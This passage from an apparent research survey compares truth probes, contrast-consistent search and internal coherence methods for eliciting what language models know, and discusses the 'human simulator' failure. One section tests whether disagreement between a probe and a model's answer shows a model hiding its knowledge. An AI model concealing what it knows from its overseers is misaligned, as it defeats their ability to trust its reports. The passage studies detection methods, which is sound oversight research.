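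Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a statement scores higher the further its activations lie in that direction.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA's true and false answers, then tested them on other questions from the same set. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe in the third column uses no labels and comes from contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question.

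| Model | Model's own estimate that the answer is true | Probe without labels | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The labelled probe did far better than the model's own estimate. But on three sets of ordinary questions, Qwen2's own estimate scored 0.93 to 0.95, about as well as a classifier that used the model's activations. Probes therefore seem most useful on misconceptions, where a tuned-minus-base gap is also supposed to help.

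The probe has an advantage in the TruthfulQA comparison because it was trained on hundreds of labelled answers in the same style. Cho and colleagues showed that length alone separates the answers poorly (0.54), but they did not address negation, which Namjoo and colleagues found much more often at the start of true answers. Some of the probe's success may come from detecting how TruthfulQA's writers phrase a correction.

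Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also did badly on three other question sets, where their average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several sets at once raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five tuned models but barely helped the three GPT-2 base models. Cho and colleagues can't say whether size or tuning explains the difference, because all their base models were small.

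Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found similar problems in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used simple statements about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean. Some were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so the models could not have learned whether they were true. Common probes often classified these confidently as true or false. The probes also transferred poorly from one subject to another, and in some settings did worse than asking the model directly.

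Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad blame several assumptions, including that the last token contains all the relevant information and that "false" is the exact opposite of "true". Their probe uses every token and has a third category for statements the model can't judge. To check whether models use the directions that probes find, they shifted the activations just before the deciding word. They then measured how much more this affected the log probability of the correct word than that of a random one. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for their probe and 0.16 for a common probe based on the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Their probe also transferred better, though they tested it only on simple relations between two things.

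### Do probes follow truth or popular opinion?

A probe could separate most true statements from false ones by detecting what people commonly write, so the best test would use statements that are popular but false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) come close to this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by using outdated beliefs. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, including Darwin. They compared false statements that were widely believed in the character's time, such as that an invisible aether carries light, with false statements on the same topics that would have seemed false even then.

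Training the model to play a character raised the probe scores of the outdated beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The model spoke in character but defended these claims only 14% of the time when challenged. It defended claims with higher probe scores more often, so the probe measured something related to belief.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate outdated beliefs from other false statements. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine of −0.003, where 1 means the same direction. This suggests that the model represents "people of that time believed this" separately from "this is true". But perpendicular probes can still give related scores if the activations tend to rise and fall together, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

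A larger problem is that modern writing mostly describes the aether as a mistake, so a probe that followed today's popular opinion would reject it too. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear, or how well it fits with other statements. Ruling this out would require testing current misconceptions with a probe that had never trained on corrections of them.

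Other evidence suggests that a probe's score partly reflects how plausible an answer looks by itself. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) blocked the flow of information from the key words of a question to the answer. The probe's output changed for some answers but stayed the same for others, even when they removed the question. The answers for which it stayed the same tended to involve less well-known people and things, and were less often correct. On obscure facts, then, a probe may measure little more than how plausible an answer sounds.

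Probes can also classify a false claim as true when the model believes it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained false facts into a Llama model and found that truth probes tended to classify them as true. This is a flaw if the probe is meant to check facts about the world, but it's what one would want from a measure of belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) likewise argues that probes capture the model's own judgement at the time, which helps predict whether it will take back an answer.

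### When a probe and an answer disagree

When a probe's result and a model's answer differ, one possible explanation is that the model is hiding what it knows. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using two early base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The table gives accuracy in per cent for GPT-J on general questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK).

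| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the model was uncertain. The probe was better calibrated than the model, which explains much of its advantage. Cases where both were confident, they disagreed, and the probe was right were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On SciQ, combining the two worked better than using either alone, so each had information that the other missed.

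Liu, Casper and colleagues also tuned GPT2-XL on labelled questions and answers, since probes learn from labels too. The tuned model's answers were more accurate than a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ. So even if a probe is more accurate than a base model's answers, that doesn't show the probe can extract knowledge that tuning can't.

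### Finding true answers by their consistency

Labels are a problem when nobody knows the answers. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe without them. It runs each question through the model twice, followed once by "yes" and once by "no". It subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" versions and all the "no" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. It then looks for a direction that makes the following penalty small:

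$$(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

Here $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the probe's probability that "yes" is correct, and $p_{\text{no}}$ is its probability that "no" is. The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero if either probability is zero. The penalty is the same if every answer is reversed, so the search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true".

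In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed internal coherence maximization, which labels a whole set of statements using a base model's token probabilities. It searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. For statements $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the predictability is

$$\sum_i \log p_{\text{base}}(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled statements})$$

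The search adds statements one at a time. A researcher can then put the labelled statements in the model's prompt or train the model on them. Wen and colleagues found that, on several datasets, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct labels.

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simpler methods could do the same. In one method, bootstrapping, the model labels some statements, the researcher puts the labelled statements in the prompt as examples, and the model labels the statements again. On sets of preference judgements and mathematics problems, this and other simple methods did nearly as well as training on a small number of correct labels.

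On TruthfulQA, showing the model four examples with random labels raised its accuracy by about 13 percentage points compared with showing none. The examples must have helped mainly by making the task clear, since their labels contained no information. On the mathematics problems, accuracy reached about 61% with random labels and 68% with correct ones. With over ten times as much training data, correct labels improved results by about ten points, while the simple methods usually gained nothing or collapsed.

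Shrivastava and colleagues also found that information from the answer key leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment. The consistency rule required two answers to a question to get the same label whenever they had the same label in the answer key. For example, several of the answers listed for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government are wrong. If the model labelled one of them false because it was obviously wrong, the rule marked the others false too. This could raise accuracy without any gain in the model's knowledge, so the result is weak evidence that the method can overcome misconceptions.

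Other results were also hard to reproduce. On the preference judgements, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished 256 examples. Without an answer key, a user wouldn't know when to stop. The search took hours on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes.

### The human simulator objection

A method that looks for a consistent set of answers may find what people believe instead of what is true. Alignment researchers call this the human simulator problem, because the method would find the model's simulation of a person's judgement. This is a particular concern for base models, which are trained to predict what people write.

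In contrast-consistent search, a probe that follows popular opinion can have zero penalty. If most people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, this probe gives "yes" a probability of one and "no" a probability of zero. The correct probe gives the opposite answer and also has zero penalty, so the penalty cannot distinguish the two. Internal coherence has the same problem. If the prompt labels as true the claims that Eve ate an apple and that broken mirrors bring bad luck, a good text predictor should predict the label "true" for other misconceptions as well.

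Stricter logical checks would help a little. Suppose one person accepts two claims, another accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. A majority accepts each claim, but a majority also rejects the statement that both are true. A method that checks enough combinations of claims could rule out some sets of majority opinions. But it would still accept the beliefs of any one person who reasoned consistently from false premises.

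Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that a similar failure happens in practice. When they added a character's opinion to the prompt, contrast-consistent search could find a direction for agreement with the character instead of truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested more methods on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They paired a right and a wrong solution to each mathematics problem and had a character in the prompt agree with one chosen at random. Most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, so the effect depends on how prominent the distraction is.

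Another test used public statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, sometimes helped but didn't reliably solve the problem.

These experiments don't directly test whether popular misconceptions replace the truth. Canavan and colleagues also used bootstrapping because the full internal coherence search required too much computation. Still, the failures show that consistency alone doesn't ensure that a method finds truth rather than a more prominent property of the statements.

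Labelled misconceptions could rule out popular opinion, because popular opinion gets them wrong. They could not rule out the opinion of a well-informed person who recognizes those misconceptions as false but holds others. Tuning has the same limit when its judges are wrong.

### What the methods need and offer

The tuned-minus-base gap requires token probabilities from both models but not their activations. It requires labels only if the user wants to set a probability floor or correct for confidence. Other methods have different requirements.

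| Method | Labels | Access to the model | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking both questions | None | Written answers | Works when the base model isn't public |
| Probe with labels | From a few dozen to over a thousand | Activations | Can detect a correct answer that the model rarely gives |
| Contrast-consistent search | None, except to decide which end means "true" | Activations | Can use questions that nobody has answered |
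| Internal coherence | None, but it needs to know which statements conflict | Token probabilities from the base model | Avoids the judges' preferences in tuning |

Asking directly is the only one of these methods that works on an assistant available only through a chat window. But the assistant's answer about what is true comes from the same tuning the user may want to check. Searching for internally coherent labels avoids that tuning but gives no separate estimate of popularity to subtract. A user could ask the base model what most people would say about each statement and compare those answers with the labels. If they matched even on well-known misconceptions, the search probably found popular opinion.

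A probe can also show whether tuning brought out information the base model already had or added new information, which the gap can't show. Suppose tuning makes "no fruit is named" much more probable. If a probe trained on unrelated subjects already classified that answer as true in the base model, the information was probably there before tuning. If the probe's classification changed only after tuning, the new training may have supplied the answer. The probe would have to work on both models and on questions unlike its training data, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found common probes least reliable on such questions.
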